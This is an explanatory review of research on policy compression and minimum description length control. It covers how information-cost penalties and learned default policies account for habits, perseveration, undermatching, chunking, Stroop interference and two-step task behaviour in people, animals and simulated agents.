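This is still not quite a habit in the animal-learning sense, because an agent that recalculated its whole policy whenever rewards changed would respond to devaluation at once. We must also assume that the frequencies P(a) change more slowly than the agent's knowledge of rewards. Suppose β = 3 and the office moves, so that right is now correct for every trip. A driver who knows this, but still has the old frequencies, turns left on 45% of trips to the office. At β = 2 the driver turns left every time, because the old frequency of right turns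 is zero, and multiplying it by any reward term still gives zero. Practice would have to change the frequencies before the driver's behaviour could change.

### Do people compress their policies?

Early tests of policy compression reanalysed data from other people's experiments. Some concerned perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action regardless of the reward it has brought. The factor P(a) would produce this tendency. Lai and Gershman designed new tasks to test the theory directly. They asked 200 people online to learn which of three keys to press for each of three pictures.

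In one task, one of three pictures appeared on 90 of 150 trials and the other two on 30 each. Each rare picture had two wrong keys, which were equally likely to be rewarded. When people made a mistake on a rare picture, they chose the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare pictures, and it was absent when all the pictures were equally common.

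The bias was clearer when two of the three pictures each had two correct keys, one of which was correct for all three. Both keys always earned a reward, so someone who cares only about reward has no reason to prefer either. People preferred the shared key by about a third of a standard deviation. They also earned more, with simpler policies, than when each picture had its own key.

The last task cut the time allowed for a response from two seconds to one. The same key was the best choice for two of the three pictures. With less time, people pressed that key more often for the third picture, where it was the second-best choice, but they did not make more mistakes of this kind on the other two.

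The theory explains the effect of time by the length of codewords. An efficient code gives frequent actions short codewords and rare ones long codewords. If the brain reads codewords at a constant number of bits per second, a more complex policy takes longer to carry out, so a deadline forces the agent to simplify its policy. In all three tasks, people with more complex policies did respond more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* connects the framework with the Hick–Hyman law, an older finding that relates response times to the number of available actions.

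Neither a standard reinforcement-learning model nor one with an added working memory predicted these biases. This is good evidence that how often people take an action overall affects what they do in a particular situation. It is weaker evidence that they are optimising anything, because a learner that strengthened whatever it did most would show similar preferences. Most participants also earned less reward than the complexity of their policies allowed, and Lai and Gershman acknowledge that other kinds of repetition, such as motor habits, may have contributed.

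### A fixed capacity or a rising price?

The theory can treat the limit as a fixed capacity or as depending on how much effort the agent chooses to make. Lai and Gershman found that people's policy complexity was about the same in the control conditions of all three tasks, which fits a fixed capacity but also fits a steady level of effort.

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, tried to separate the cost of complexity from the cost of time. In their model, people choose the complexity I that maximises

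$$\frac{V(I) - \text{mental cost}(I)}{\text{response time}(I) + \text{gap between trials}},$$

where V(I) is the highest average reward available at that complexity. Suppose a simple policy earns 0.5 points in half a second and a complex one 0.75 points in a full second. If the next trial starts immediately, the simple policy earns more per second, 1 point against 0.75. If there is a two-second gap between trials, the complex policy is better, at 0.25 points per second against 0.2.

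Liu and colleagues varied the gap from zero to two seconds for 97 people, and policies became more complex as the gap grew. Policies were also more complex when people had more pictures to learn, in experiments with 99 and 153 people. Higher pay had the same effect in an experiment where 119 people could win either 0.025 or 2.5 cents for a correct response. These changes would not occur if people had a fixed capacity and always used all of it. The result for the number of pictures differs from earlier work by Gershman's group, in which complexity did not rise steadily with the number of things to remember.

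Even after allowing for time, people used simpler policies than the ones that would have earned them the most. Liu and colleagues compared models with no mental penalty for complexity, a penalty proportional to complexity, and a penalty with an added squared term, so that each extra bit adds a larger penalty than the last. The model with the squared term fitted best in all four experiments. This kind of penalty could look like a fixed capacity, since people would stop adding bits when the penalty for the next one became too large.

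In the driver's case, pure habits would be less common than partial ones if the penalty per bit rose with each additional bit of information. The first bit about the destination increases reward at a rate of about 0.32 per bit, so the driver ignores the destination altogether only if the penalty for that bit is higher. The driver may still respond somewhat to the destination even if the penalty for later bits exceeds 0.32.

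The evidence for a penalty of this shape is indirect. Liu and colleagues infer the penalty from the gap between what people did and what would have earned the most, so incomplete learning of the keys could be mistaken for an unwillingness to use more information. They also had to adjust the model for the experiment on pay, because it predicted that people would ignore the pictures completely when less than a cent was at stake, and people did not. To fix this, they assumed that a correct answer in the low-pay condition felt 75% as valuable as one in the high-pay condition. It is plausible that people like being right, but the researchers chose the 75% figure to make the model fit.

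### Animals that spread their choices too evenly

Under the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein described in 1961, an animal divides its choices between two options in proportion to the rewards it gets from them. If one feeding site supplies twice as much food as another, the animal visits it twice as often. In practice, animals usually undermatch, visiting the poorer site more often than the law predicts, and they rarely overmatch.

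*Undermatching Is a Consequence of Policy Compression* (2023) attributes this to limited information. Suppose the left site is richer in half of an animal's sessions and the right site in the other half, so that overall the animal goes left and right equally often. The factor P(a) then pulls its choices towards an even split in every session, and does so more strongly when its policy can hold less information. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent with limited capacity can match or undermatch but cannot overmatch.

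Data from mice confirmed a new prediction about which conditions make undermatching worse. Patients with Parkinson's disease undermatched less when their dopamine levels were higher, which would make sense if dopamine raises the complexity of people's policies.

Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, show that the argument depends on the environment. They calculated the best fixed rates for visiting sites where food runs out and returns. An animal that keeps to fixed rates does not respond to changes in its situation, so its policy complexity is zero. Yet the best fixed rates can produce overmatching if food returns differently at different sites, for example at random at one and on a regular schedule at another. Undermatching can also be optimal without any compression if the animal is less certain about the poorer site. Undermatching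 is therefore weak evidence for compression unless the experimenter knows how the food returns and what the animal has learned about it.

Experiments on dopamine test the theory's mechanism more directly. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right. The pattern varied in contrast, and in each block of trials a correct response to one side brought twice as much water. The mice obtained close to the maximum reward possible for the complexity of their policies. Their dopamine neurons also responded less to reward when policy complexity was higher, as they would if the brain subtracted a penalty for complexity from the reward signal that drives learning. This correlation fits the theory well, but it cannot show that the penalty simplified the policies.

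### Chunks of action

An agent can save information by responding the same way to different situations. It can also save information across time by performing a familiar sequence of actions without checking the situation at each step. Psychologists call such a sequence a chunk.

Suppose four pictures each require a different key, and the pictures always come in pairs, either 1 then 2 or 3 then 4, with equal probability. Someone who treats every picture separately uses 2 bits per press. Someone who has learned the pairs needs 1 bit to tell which pair has begun and nothing for the second press, an average of half a bit per press. They can also start the second press before its picture appears. But if picture 4 one day follows picture 1, they will probably press key 2.

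In *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023) modelled people pressing keys in response to a sequence of signals. Their model joins signals into longer units, or chunks, when this improves a combination of speed and accuracy. It predicts that people will chunk more when the sequence contains chunks, and will learn longer chunks when they aim for speed. Two experiments supported these predictions.

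Neuroscience research links chunking to the dorsolateral striatum, which rats need for habits. *Sensory Compression as a Unifying Principle for Action Chunking and Time Coding* notes that activity in this region also tracks the passage of time, and proposes that chunking and time tracking both result from compression of the information that reaches it. Far more cortical neurons project to the striatum than there are striatal neurons to receive their signals, so the information has to pass through a bottleneck.

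Kumar, Le Cauchois and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Cortical Input Separates Control from Dynamics in Striatum*, joined a cortical module and a striatal module by a narrow, noisy channel and trained the whole network by reinforcement learning. Across three tasks, the cortical module learned to send a few simple control signals, while the striatal module learned to generate stable activity that kept track of time. The researchers built in the two modules and the channel, but training produced the division of labour. This division resembles the one in dual-process theories, in that one part directs a routine and another carries it out. It does not amount to deliberation, because a module can direct a routine without comparing possible actions before choosing one.

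### Deciding for one reason

Policy complexity does not measure every kind of simplicity. Someone choosing between two flats could take the cheaper one or weigh several attributes. Both rules can have the same policy complexity, although the first can be written down in fewer words.

Binz and colleagues trained a network to learn how to learn, using many small problems that each had their own hidden weights for the attributes of two options. The network had to work out from a few examples how to choose in each new problem. Training rewarded accurate choices but penalised the description length of the network itself, so it favoured a more elaborate way of learning only if the gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty for the extra bits.

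The network's shortcut depended on what information it had in advance. When the attributes came ranked by importance, it learned to decide by the most important one, a strategy known as one-reason decision making. When it had information only on whether each attribute counted for or against an option, it weighted them all equally. With neither kind of information, it combined the attributes with unequal weights. Psychologists had long before proposed the first two strategies as rules of thumb that people use, but the network learned them without being programmed to use them.

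A one-reason rule discards information about the options, like the driver who ignores the destination. But the network's rule still responds to the situation, because its choice changes whenever a different flat is cheaper. The result is therefore a better model of intuitive judgement than of perseveration, and it shows that the measure of complexity affects which kind of automatic behaviour appears.

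### What one pathway cannot explain

A single pathway with a penalty for using information can explain much of what psychologists call control. When more is at stake, the agent uses more information and tailors its actions more closely to the situation, as people did in the experiment on pay. When time is short, it falls back on what it usually does. Control in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require switching between systems.

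Low policy complexity does not explain some automatic behaviour well. It explains responses that ignore the situation, but practice can also make a response to a particular situation automatic. Typing is a standard example of an automatic skill, yet a good typist's policy is complex because each letter requires a different key. The people who learned to detect letters in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments also developed an automatic skill that required a complex policy. Chunking helps explain automatic typing of familiar sequences, but a typist can also copy a string of random letters.

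This account of habit leaves out deliberation. The formula for the best policy takes the values Q(s,a) as given, whether they come from stored experience or from a long search through possible futures. Lai and Gershman point out that model-based methods need more computation than model-free ones but do not necessarily produce a more complex policy. A penalty on complexity therefore gives an agent no particular reason to avoid planning, and it does not determine when planning should start. If the penalty falls to zero, the habit disappears and the agent has one accurate policy, with no separate deliberative process.

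P(a) is the closest thing in the formula to a second process. It summarises the agent's past behaviour and influences each new choice, but the summary is very crude because it records only how often the agent takes each action, not when. Moskovitz and colleagues replace P(a) with a network that can learn habits tied to particular situations, and penalise that network's complexity instead.

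## How does minimising description length divide an agent's behaviour between two policies?

For most of a journey, the right action depends on the road and hardly at all on the destination. A driver slows for a bend and stops at a red light whether the trip ends at the office or the airport. A default policy, π₀(a|s), can represent habits like these because it has separate action probabilities for each situation. But a default policy with enough detail could copy everything the agent does instead of summarising it. MDL-C limits the detail with a complexity penalty, whereas earlier methods relied on the designer to do so.

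### One shared policy for many tasks

Training a single network on several tasks often goes badly, because learning one task disturbs what the network has learned about another. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, gave each task i its own policy πᵢ and linked the tasks through a shared policy π₀. Leaving aside a bonus for exploration, each task policy maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from the shared policy:

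$$E[R_i] - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where λ is the reward that the agent gives up for each nat of departure. The best task policy follows the formula from policy compression, with π₀(a|s) in place of P(a) and 1/λ in place of β, except that the expected reward Q also takes off the penalties the agent will pay later. Training meanwhile moves the shared policy towards the average of the task policies, weighted by how often each one visits the situation.

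Suppose again that a driver turns left for the office on 90% of trips and right on the rest. Between junctions every trip continues straight on, so the shared policy does too and the penalty is zero for every task. At the junction the shared policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to a left turn. If the driver always turns the correct way, the penalty there is 0.11 nats on a trip to the office and 2.3 nats on any other trip, or 0.33 nats on average.

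The shared policy can be a summary only because it does not receive the task's identity as an input. Teh and colleagues point out that with a single task, the shared policy would match the task policy and the penalty would vanish. They also worried that if the agent solved an easy task first, all the policies might settle on that solution before finding any reward in the other tasks, so they added the bonus for varied actions to keep the agent exploring.

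### Choosing what to hide

In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) built their method around hiding information from the default policy. They trained simulated bodies, including a four-legged walker and a humanoid, to reach targets, push boxes and collect apples in a maze. The agent received all the available information, while the default policy received only what the researchers allowed. In most experiments this was the position of the body's own joints, so the default policy could learn how to walk but not where to go.

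The researchers compared default policies that received different inputs. In most tasks, learning sped up most when the default policy received only information about the body. In a few, such as pushing a box to a target, also giving it the box's position helped. A default policy that received all the agent's inputs could in principle copy the agent exactly, and would then put little pressure on the agent to behave similarly across contexts. The method made little difference for simple bodies or for tasks that gave frequent reward.

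The divergence between the two policies also showed where the walker needed information about its goal. The divergence was low while the walker travelled between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the walker had to stop and turn.

In another set of experiments, agents explored three-dimensional worlds with 648 possible actions. One default policy had no inputs, so it was a learned version of P(a). It gave about 70% of its probability to moving forwards and 10% to moving backwards. Agents that used it did better than agents whose default policy gave all 648 actions equal probability.

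Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, started from a penalty on information instead. They penalised how much an agent's action A reveals about its goal G once its situation S is known. This equals the average departure from a default policy that averages over goals:

$$I(A;G\,|\,S) = E\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(A|S,G)\,\|\,\pi_0(A|S)\big)\big].$$

The driver's average of 0.33 nats at the junction is an example. The averaging is often infeasible, so Goyal and colleagues passed the goal through a noisy internal code and penalised the information in the code. Their agent never follows the default policy directly. It departs from that policy in what they call decision states, where the goal changes what the agent should do. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of each arm, the only decision state is the junction. Goyal and colleagues later rewarded new agents for seeking out such states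 when exploring.

All three methods require someone to decide beforehand which information belongs to the goal and which to the situation. This is fairly obvious for a walking robot but was less so for the box, and an animal has no designer to label its inputs.

### What MDL-C optimises

MDL-C gives both policies the same inputs and makes the default policy pay for its complexity. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, introduced the method for learning many tasks, and later work applied it to psychology. The agent maximises

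$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi|\pi_0)\big].$$

Here π is the control policy, which chooses the actions. L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, and L(π|π₀) is the extra length needed to describe the control policy given the default policy. This extra length is the KL divergence between the two policies, so it is zero wherever they agree.

The bracketed term is the two-part code L(M) + L(D|M), where the model M is the default policy. For the data D, Moskovitz and colleagues chose the situations and actions that the best policy for each task would produce, though an agent could try to compress many other things, including its predictions about the world. The agent doesn't know the best policies, so it uses its control policy as a substitute once that policy has become good at the task. In a version that mixes tasks from the start, the default policy learns only from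 episodes that earned more than a set amount of reward.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* that this differs from ordinary data compression. A file stays the same while a program compresses it, but an agent's behaviour changes during training, partly in response to the penalty. The agent can therefore reduce the total description length either by finding a better summary of what it does or by doing things that are easier to summarise. For example, if two routes to the airport take about the same time, the agent will tend to prefer the one that begins like the route to the office.

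### Measuring the length of a network

To put a length on a neural network, MDL-C uses a variational code. Writing down a weight to the nearest thousandth between 0 and 1 takes about 10 bits, while the nearest tenth takes about 3.3. If the network behaves just as well with the rougher value, the extra digits are a waste. The code therefore describes a distribution ν over weights instead of one exact setting:

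$$L(D) = E_{w\sim\nu}\big[-\log p_w(D)\big] + D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,p).$$

The first term is the average description length of the data under weights w drawn from ν. The second is the penalty for making ν more specific than the prior p. A network's description is longer when its behaviour depends on many precise weights than when it tolerates a lot of error in them.

MDL-C uses priors that favour sparse networks, in which most weights have no effect. The simulations of human and animal behaviour use a prior whose density is proportional to 1/|w| for each weight w. Under this prior, a weight is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10, so the density is much higher near zero. Because the prior's total probability is infinite, it determines the differences in description length between networks but not their absolute lengths.

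Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a reason for such priors that doesn't depend on storage. Suppose related tasks form clusters, with their best weights close together. Let β be the squared spread within a cluster divided by the squared spread of all the tasks. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient that penalises information.) After learning one task, the best guess at the centre of its cluster is (1 − β) times the weights just learned. If β is 0.2, the agent should keep 80% of each weight. If β is 1, the learned weights provide no information about other tasks in the cluster, so the guess is zero. An agent that has seen few tasks doesn't know β, and assuming that small values are more likely leads to one of the sparse priors. The derivation assumes that tasks scatter evenly in every direction around their centres, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

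Variational dropout turns all this into a training procedure by multiplying each weight by random noise:

$$w = \mu\,(1 + \sqrt{v}\,\varepsilon),$$

where μ is the weight's central value, ε is a random number drawn from a standard bell curve, and v sets the amount of noise. At v = 0.01 the weight typically varies by 10%. At v = 4 the noise is twice the size of the weight and reverses its sign about three times in ten. Training adjusts both μ and v. The complexity penalty falls as v rises, so noise grows in every weight until it damages the default policy's match with the control policy. A weight that contributes little drowns in its own noise, while one that the match depends on stays precise.

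### Learning one task after another

When tasks arrive in sequence, training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws a new task.
2. The control policy learns the task by trial and error, collecting reward and paying a penalty for departing from the current default policy.
3. The agent adds a record of the control policy's action probabilities to a store that it keeps across tasks.
4. The default policy learns to reproduce everything in the store, subject to the penalty on its own complexity.

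In the experiments with sequences of tasks, the control policy starts afresh with each new task and only the default policy carries over. Early in a new task, when reward is hard to find, the pull towards the default policy guides the control policy. The researchers test how much this speeds up learning and find that the effect depends on what the tasks have in common.

The procedure needs some manual scheduling. For simulated walking and pole-balancing, the default policy began to learn only halfway through training on each task, because the earlier behaviour was too poor to be worth summarising. The complexity penalty was phased in between 70% and 80% of the way through, because starting it too early can remove so many weights that the network learns nothing.

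### When is a cue worth reading?

The Stroop task illustrates how the two lengths trade off. People see the name of a colour printed in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and a cue indicates whether to read the word or name the ink colour. In the main simulation of this task by Moskovitz and colleagues, the correct response was to read the word on 80% of trials. The word and the ink agreed on half of the remaining trials, so reading the word gave the wrong answer on 10% of all trials.

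The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the simulation. Suppose the control policy gives 0.9 to the right answer on every trial, and the default policy gives 0.9 to whatever the word says. Where they agree, the divergence is zero. When the word is "red" and the right answer is "blue", it is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}.$$

The default policy could avoid this by also using the task cue and the ink. If that adds 20 nats to its description, it shortens the total description only after 12 such trials, or about 120 trials in all. Suppose also that the word-reading rule takes 10 nats to describe and that treating both answers as equally likely takes none.

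| Default policy | Length of description (nats) | Average divergence per trial (nats) | Total after 40 trials | Total after 80 trials | Total after 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers equally likely | 0 | 0.37 | **14.7** | 29.4 | 73.6 |
| Follows the word | 10 | 0.18 | 17.0 | **24.1** | 45.2 |
| Uses the word, the ink and the cue | 30 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | **30.0** |

With little experience, the total description length is shortest when the agent has no habit. After about 50 trials it is shortest with a crude habit, and after about 115 with a habit that depends on the instruction.

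By this reasoning, any cue that keeps improving the match should eventually become worth reading, since the savings add up and the description is written only once. In the simulation, though, the default policy learned to ignore both the cue and the ink over 15,000 training trials. This is probably because each update weighs the complexity penalty against a small batch of trials, a single trial in this task, rather than all the trials so far, so the savings never accumulate. In the illustration, the cue would save an average of 0.18 nats per trial however long practice lasted, and if the penalty for reading it were larger than that, the default policy would never read it. Whether the policy learns to read the cue therefore depends on how often conflicts occur, not on how many there have been. The original algorithm for sequences of tasks is closer to the textbook principle because it adds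 up the divergences over everything in the store.

The simulations differ from a literal code in other ways. Complexity is averaged over the network's weights, so a network with twice as many equally precise weights does not count as twice as long. The simulations also use separate multipliers for the two lengths instead of a single λ, because the noise in a network's weights is only a proxy for the length of the shortest program that would behave the same way. Moskovitz and colleagues varied the multiplier on complexity and measured the plain sum of the two lengths. With a small multiplier, the default policy was accurate but complex. With a large one, it was close to random, so the control policy had to depart from it constantly. In the four tasks they examined, the sum was smallest at a multiplier of one. Training the default policy with that multiplier gives the two lengths equal weight,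 so the result shows that the optimisation works but is not separate evidence that brains do the same.

### What training decided and what the designers decided

The strongest result for MDL-C is that the default policy learns which inputs to ignore. In a grid of four connected rooms with changing goals, both networks received the agent's position, its immediate surroundings, its last action, its last reward and the location of the goal. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the default policy came to ignore the goal and the last reward, although no input was labelled as the goal. Averaged over many goals, the agent's position and recent direction predict its next step better, since it is usually heading for the nearest door. The two policies diverged most in the doorways, which are decision states because the best direction there depends on the goal.

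The researchers measured these preferences by putting an adjustable gate on each input and tracking how far it stayed open. The gates themselves might have created the preferences, but in the later simulations the researchers kept the complexity penalty from acting on the gates directly, so a gate could close only if the network had little use for the input behind it.

The learned restrictions were sometimes better than the obvious ones. In the pole-balancing tasks, the default policy ignored only the label that identified the task, as a designer would have arranged. For a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run, it also ignored several velocity measurements. When the researchers hid the task label and those velocity measurements by hand from an unpenalised default policy, the agent did slightly better than one with only the task label hidden, but still not as well as MDL-C. The penalty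 must therefore do something useful inside the network besides selecting its inputs.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained an agent with both networks but no complexity penalty, which separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of having a second pathway. Without the penalty, the default policy kept using the goal and matched the control policy almost perfectly everywhere in the grid, so the two networks no longer did different jobs. This is good evidence that the pressure to compress produces the division of labour, at least in an agent that already has two pathways.

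The designers chose to build two pathways and to have the control policy choose the actions. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement follows from first principles, because an agent that compresses its behaviour needs one process to solve tasks and another to compress the solutions. That argument supports having a summary of the solutions. It gives weaker support for making the summary a second policy that could act by itself, since an agent might keep its summary in a part of the network that never proposes an action. The argument also doesn't limit the number of policies to two. The researchers suggest one default policy for each cluster of tasks in the original paper, and a hierarchy with several levels in the later ones, but they built neither.

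The two networks' roles can also depend on the settings. In the two-step task, planning in one network and model-free choice in the other separated cleanly only when the multipliers were carefully chosen.

### Why the agent never decides to start thinking

Both the default policy and the control policy produce action probabilities at every step, but the agent uses only the control policy's to choose its action. Removing the default network after training would therefore not change the agent's next action. Past habits affect behaviour through the penalty, which has shaped the control network's weights and continues to shape them during any further learning.

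Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that the same calculation can also be described as the control network adjusting the default policy's proposal, or endorsing it by making no change. Described this way, MDL-C resembles the default-interventionist theories in which reflection may correct a quick answer. In the MDL-C simulations, however, the proposal and correction are only a way of describing the calculation. One version of Distral does work this way, adding the outputs of the shared network and a task network to get each choice, so removing the shared network would change behaviour immediately.

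Either way, the agent has no trigger for deliberation. It never has to decide whether control is worth using, because it has already run the control network by the time it could compare the two policies. The divergence between the policies would be a natural signal to start deliberating, but the agent can't calculate it without the control policy's output. A rule that compares the uncertainty of habits and plans has the same problem.

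The agent might need less computation if it used the default policy's uncertainty to decide when to consult the control policy. This would work fairly well in the four rooms, because the default policy is close to random in the doorways, where the goal matters. It would fail on the Stroop task. When the word "red" is printed in blue ink and the instruction is to name the ink colour, the default policy still strongly favours reading the word, so the agent would not consult its control policy and would say "red".

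The two policy networks have the same size and structure, and each normally runs once per step, so the control policy isn't deliberation in the sense of extra computation. The Stroop simulation is a partial exception. To produce reaction times, the researchers showed the agent the same stimulus up to five times, until the control policy's confidence was high enough to give an answer. The researchers wrote in this stopping rule, and it applies only after the control policy has started running.

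MDL-C therefore explains how one process can come to depend on the current goal while another does not. To explain why an agent sometimes acts without using the control policy, it would need something like the value of computation, with a penalty for running the control network. The objective has no such term, because it penalises disagreement with the default policy, and a control policy that runs and agrees with the default incurs no penalty.

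### Two kinds of simplicity

The measure of complexity in L(π₀) differs from mutual information. Suppose two lamps are each on or off at random. One rule is to press the left key if the first lamp is on and the right key otherwise. Another is to press left if the lamps match and right if they don't. Both rules are deterministic and use the left key half the time, so both have a policy complexity of exactly 1 bit. But a network can follow the first rule with a single weight on one input, while the second requires an extra layer of units to combine the inputs. MDL-C therefore treats the second rule as more complex, although policy compression treats the two as equally simple. The researchers used a similar contrast in their version of the two-step task, where an agent has to combine inputs, as in the matching rule, to use a cue about which choice leads where.

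A penalty on description length leaves room for automatic skills such as typing, provided that the situations they cover come up often enough. A limit on mutual information counts against the typist's policy at every keystroke, by up to 4.7 bits if all 26 letters are equally common. But a list of which key goes with which letter takes only about 122 bits to describe once, and the typist can use it for life. In the 2022 paper, Moskovitz and colleagues give the example of a tennis swing, an intricate set of movements that becomes automatic with repetition.

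The other length, L(π|π₀), is closely related to mutual information. If the default policy ignores the goal but is otherwise as accurate as possible, the average divergence is the quantity that Goyal and colleagues penalised. If the complexity penalty is heavy enough that the default policy can represent only the overall frequency of each action, the average divergence becomes the policy complexity I(S;A), and the method reduces to policy compression. An even heavier penalty makes the default policy treat all actions alike. With no penalty, the default policy copies the control policy, and neither length affects the optimisation. The weight on complexity determines which of these cases MDL-C produces.

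### Compression without a shortage

Moskovitz and colleagues regard simplicity as an advantage, whereas in theories of limited capacity it is usually a concession, because the agent would do better with a more complex policy if it had the capacity for one. A default policy that has learned from only a few tasks may pick up features that those tasks happen to share, and then bias the control policy towards the wrong behaviour on the next task. A penalty on complexity removes from the default policy whatever the evidence does not yet justify. In the pole-balancing experiments, for example, an unpenalised default policy that had learned only to keep the pole upright prevented the agent from learning to swing it up.

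The agent's design supports this reading. The default network has as many units as the control network, so only the penalty limits it to simple behaviour. Compression also doesn't save resources overall, because MDL-C runs two networks where an ordinary agent runs one, and it also stores past behaviour for the default policy to learn from.

The original paper was less clear on this point. It introduces compression partly as a response to scarcity, arguing that no agent could process and store everything relevant from its past. The later papers drop that motivation and say the framework doesn't rest on fixed limits. The two explanations are compatible, because a brain short of capacity could also benefit from generalising, but they predict different things about an agent with plenty of capacity. Such an agent should have little use for habits if they exist to save resources, but if they exist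 because simple summaries carry over to new tasks, it should keep them as long as it expects new tasks that resemble the old ones.

The mathematical analysis of MDL-C assumes that tasks are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which Moskovitz and colleagues describe as unrealistic outside the laboratory. For example, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road has a default policy that is well compressed but suited to the roads they left.

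## Does the simulated agent behave as people and animals do?

To test whether MDL-C is relevant to real minds, Moskovitz and colleagues ran the agent through simplified versions of well-known experiments on control, reward learning and judgement. For each experiment, they trained a new agent of the same generic design to earn reward. They never trained the agents to imitate people or animals, so any resemblance must come from the task, the two networks and the penalties.

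### Practice against instructions

In the navigation simulation, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent should reach, and one goal came up more often than the other. The trained agent could reach either. With the control network removed and the default policy acting alone, the agent went to the more common goal every time, whatever the cue. As in the simulation with four connected rooms, the default policy had learned to ignore information about the goal.

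People with prefrontal damage make similar mistakes. In a case that Ciaramelli reported in 2008, a patient trying to reach a new destination often ended up at a familiar one. Frequent reminders of the goal helped, as did rehearsing it aloud, but an uninformative warning did not. Reminders could not have helped the damaged agent, because its remaining network did not use the goal cue. This difference suggests that the patient could still act on a goal but had trouble keeping it in mind.

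In the Stroop task, both people and the agent are slower to name the ink colour when the word names a different colour. The agent's default policy favours the word, and the penalty for departing from that policy lowers the probability that the control policy gives to the ink colour. The agent therefore needs more passes through the network before it answers. On the other kinds of trial, the two policies favour the same answer, and the agent responds sooner.

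Practice can change which response is automatic. In an older experiment, people learned arbitrary colour names for shapes, so that an irregular pentagon might be called "blue" whatever its actual colour. At first, conflict between the two names slowed shape-naming more than colour-naming. After long practice on the shapes, the pattern reversed. The agent showed a similar reversal over 44,000 training trials, which is good evidence that its automatic responses depend on training rather than a built-in preference for one kind of input. An earlier neural network model by Cohen and colleagues also produced the reversal, so the result isn't evidence for compression in particular.

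People who can choose between two versions of the Stroop task tend to avoid the one with more conflicts, and the agent did the same. This follows almost directly from the objective, which penalises the agent for departing from its default policy at each conflict, so it does better overall in the version with fewer conflicts. Earlier models that penalise departures from a fixed default create the same incentive. MDL-C adds an explanation of how the default is learned.

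### How to read the two-step task

In a popular version of the two-step task, the first choice is between two rockets. Each flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. Suppose someone takes the red rocket, lands on the planet it rarely visits, and wins. A model-free learner credits the rocket for the win and takes it again, while a planner credits the planet and switches to the blue rocket, which usually goes there.

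Researchers separate these influences with a logistic regression that predicts whether a person will repeat their last choice of rocket. An effect of reward alone counts as model-free, and an interaction between reward and the type of flight counts as model-based. The intercept measures people's general tendency to repeat their choice.

*Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* reports human coefficients of 0.55 for reward, 0.20 for the combination and 1.46 for the intercept. The percentages in the last column follow from these coefficients if we code winning and a common flight as +1 and their opposites as −1, and ignore any separate effect of the flight.

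| What happened last time | Model-free learner | Planner | People's chance of repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common flight, won | more likely to repeat | more likely to repeat | 90% |
| Rare flight, won | more likely to repeat | less likely to repeat | 86% |
| Common flight, lost | less likely to repeat | less likely to repeat | 67% |
| Rare flight, lost | less likely to repeat | more likely to repeat | 75% |

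People repeated their choice more often after a win, as a model-free learner would. But after a loss, they repeated it more often if the flight had been rare, as a planner would.

In Moskovitz and colleagues' version of the task, the two first-stage options sometimes swapped their usual destinations and a cue signalled the swap, so planning required a more complex policy than model-free choice did. Under settings that the researchers describe as carefully chosen, the control policy showed the pattern of choices expected from planning, and the default policy showed the pattern expected from model-free choice. Overall, the agent's choices resembled a planner's, as people's do in some studies. Removing the control network shifted behaviour away from planning, as disrupting the prefrontal cortex does in people.

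When the researchers tried a wider range of settings, most produced mixed patterns rather than that clean split. Model-based, model-free or merely repetitive behaviour could dominate in either policy, so under some settings the supposed habit network was the one that looked like a planner.

Moskovitz and colleagues count this flexibility in the theory's favour, because people and animals usually show mixed patterns too. This is reasonable, since a theory that required a clean split would be wrong about most of the data. But a model that can put any pattern in either network could also have fit the opposite findings. The mixtures would be better evidence if researchers first estimated an agent's settings from another task and then used them to predict the mixture.

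Choosing as a planner would also doesn't prove that an agent searches through possible futures. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* (Sandbrink and Summerfield, 2024) describes single recurrent networks that learn by model-free methods across many tasks and still match animals and people on problems of this kind. Moskovitz and colleagues reply that such networks can learn model-based computations. Even so, an agent doesn't need a second network to behave like a planner. The second network in MDL-C explains why a simpler policy might exist alongside the planner.

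### Repeating and persisting

Rats that choose between two ports, each with a slowly drifting chance of giving juice, go back to ports that have given juice, but they also perseverate, meaning they repeat earlier choices whether or not those were rewarded. When Moskovitz and colleagues simulated this task, an agent trained only to maximise reward went back to rewarded ports but did not perseverate. The MDL-C agent showed both behaviours, because its default policy learns to predict what the control policy has been doing, and the penalty then discourages the control policy from doing anything else.

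Contingency degradation tests how readily an animal gives up an action that is no longer useful. At first, food arrives only when the animal presses a lever, and later it arrives regardless. Animals then press less, but they adjust more slowly after long training. The simulated agent showed the same pattern. Early in training, only the control policy has learned to press, and it can change quickly. With more training, the default policy learns to copy it, and the control policy is then penalized for stopping. Removing the default network weakened this effect of long training, much as damage to the dorsolateral striatum does in rats.

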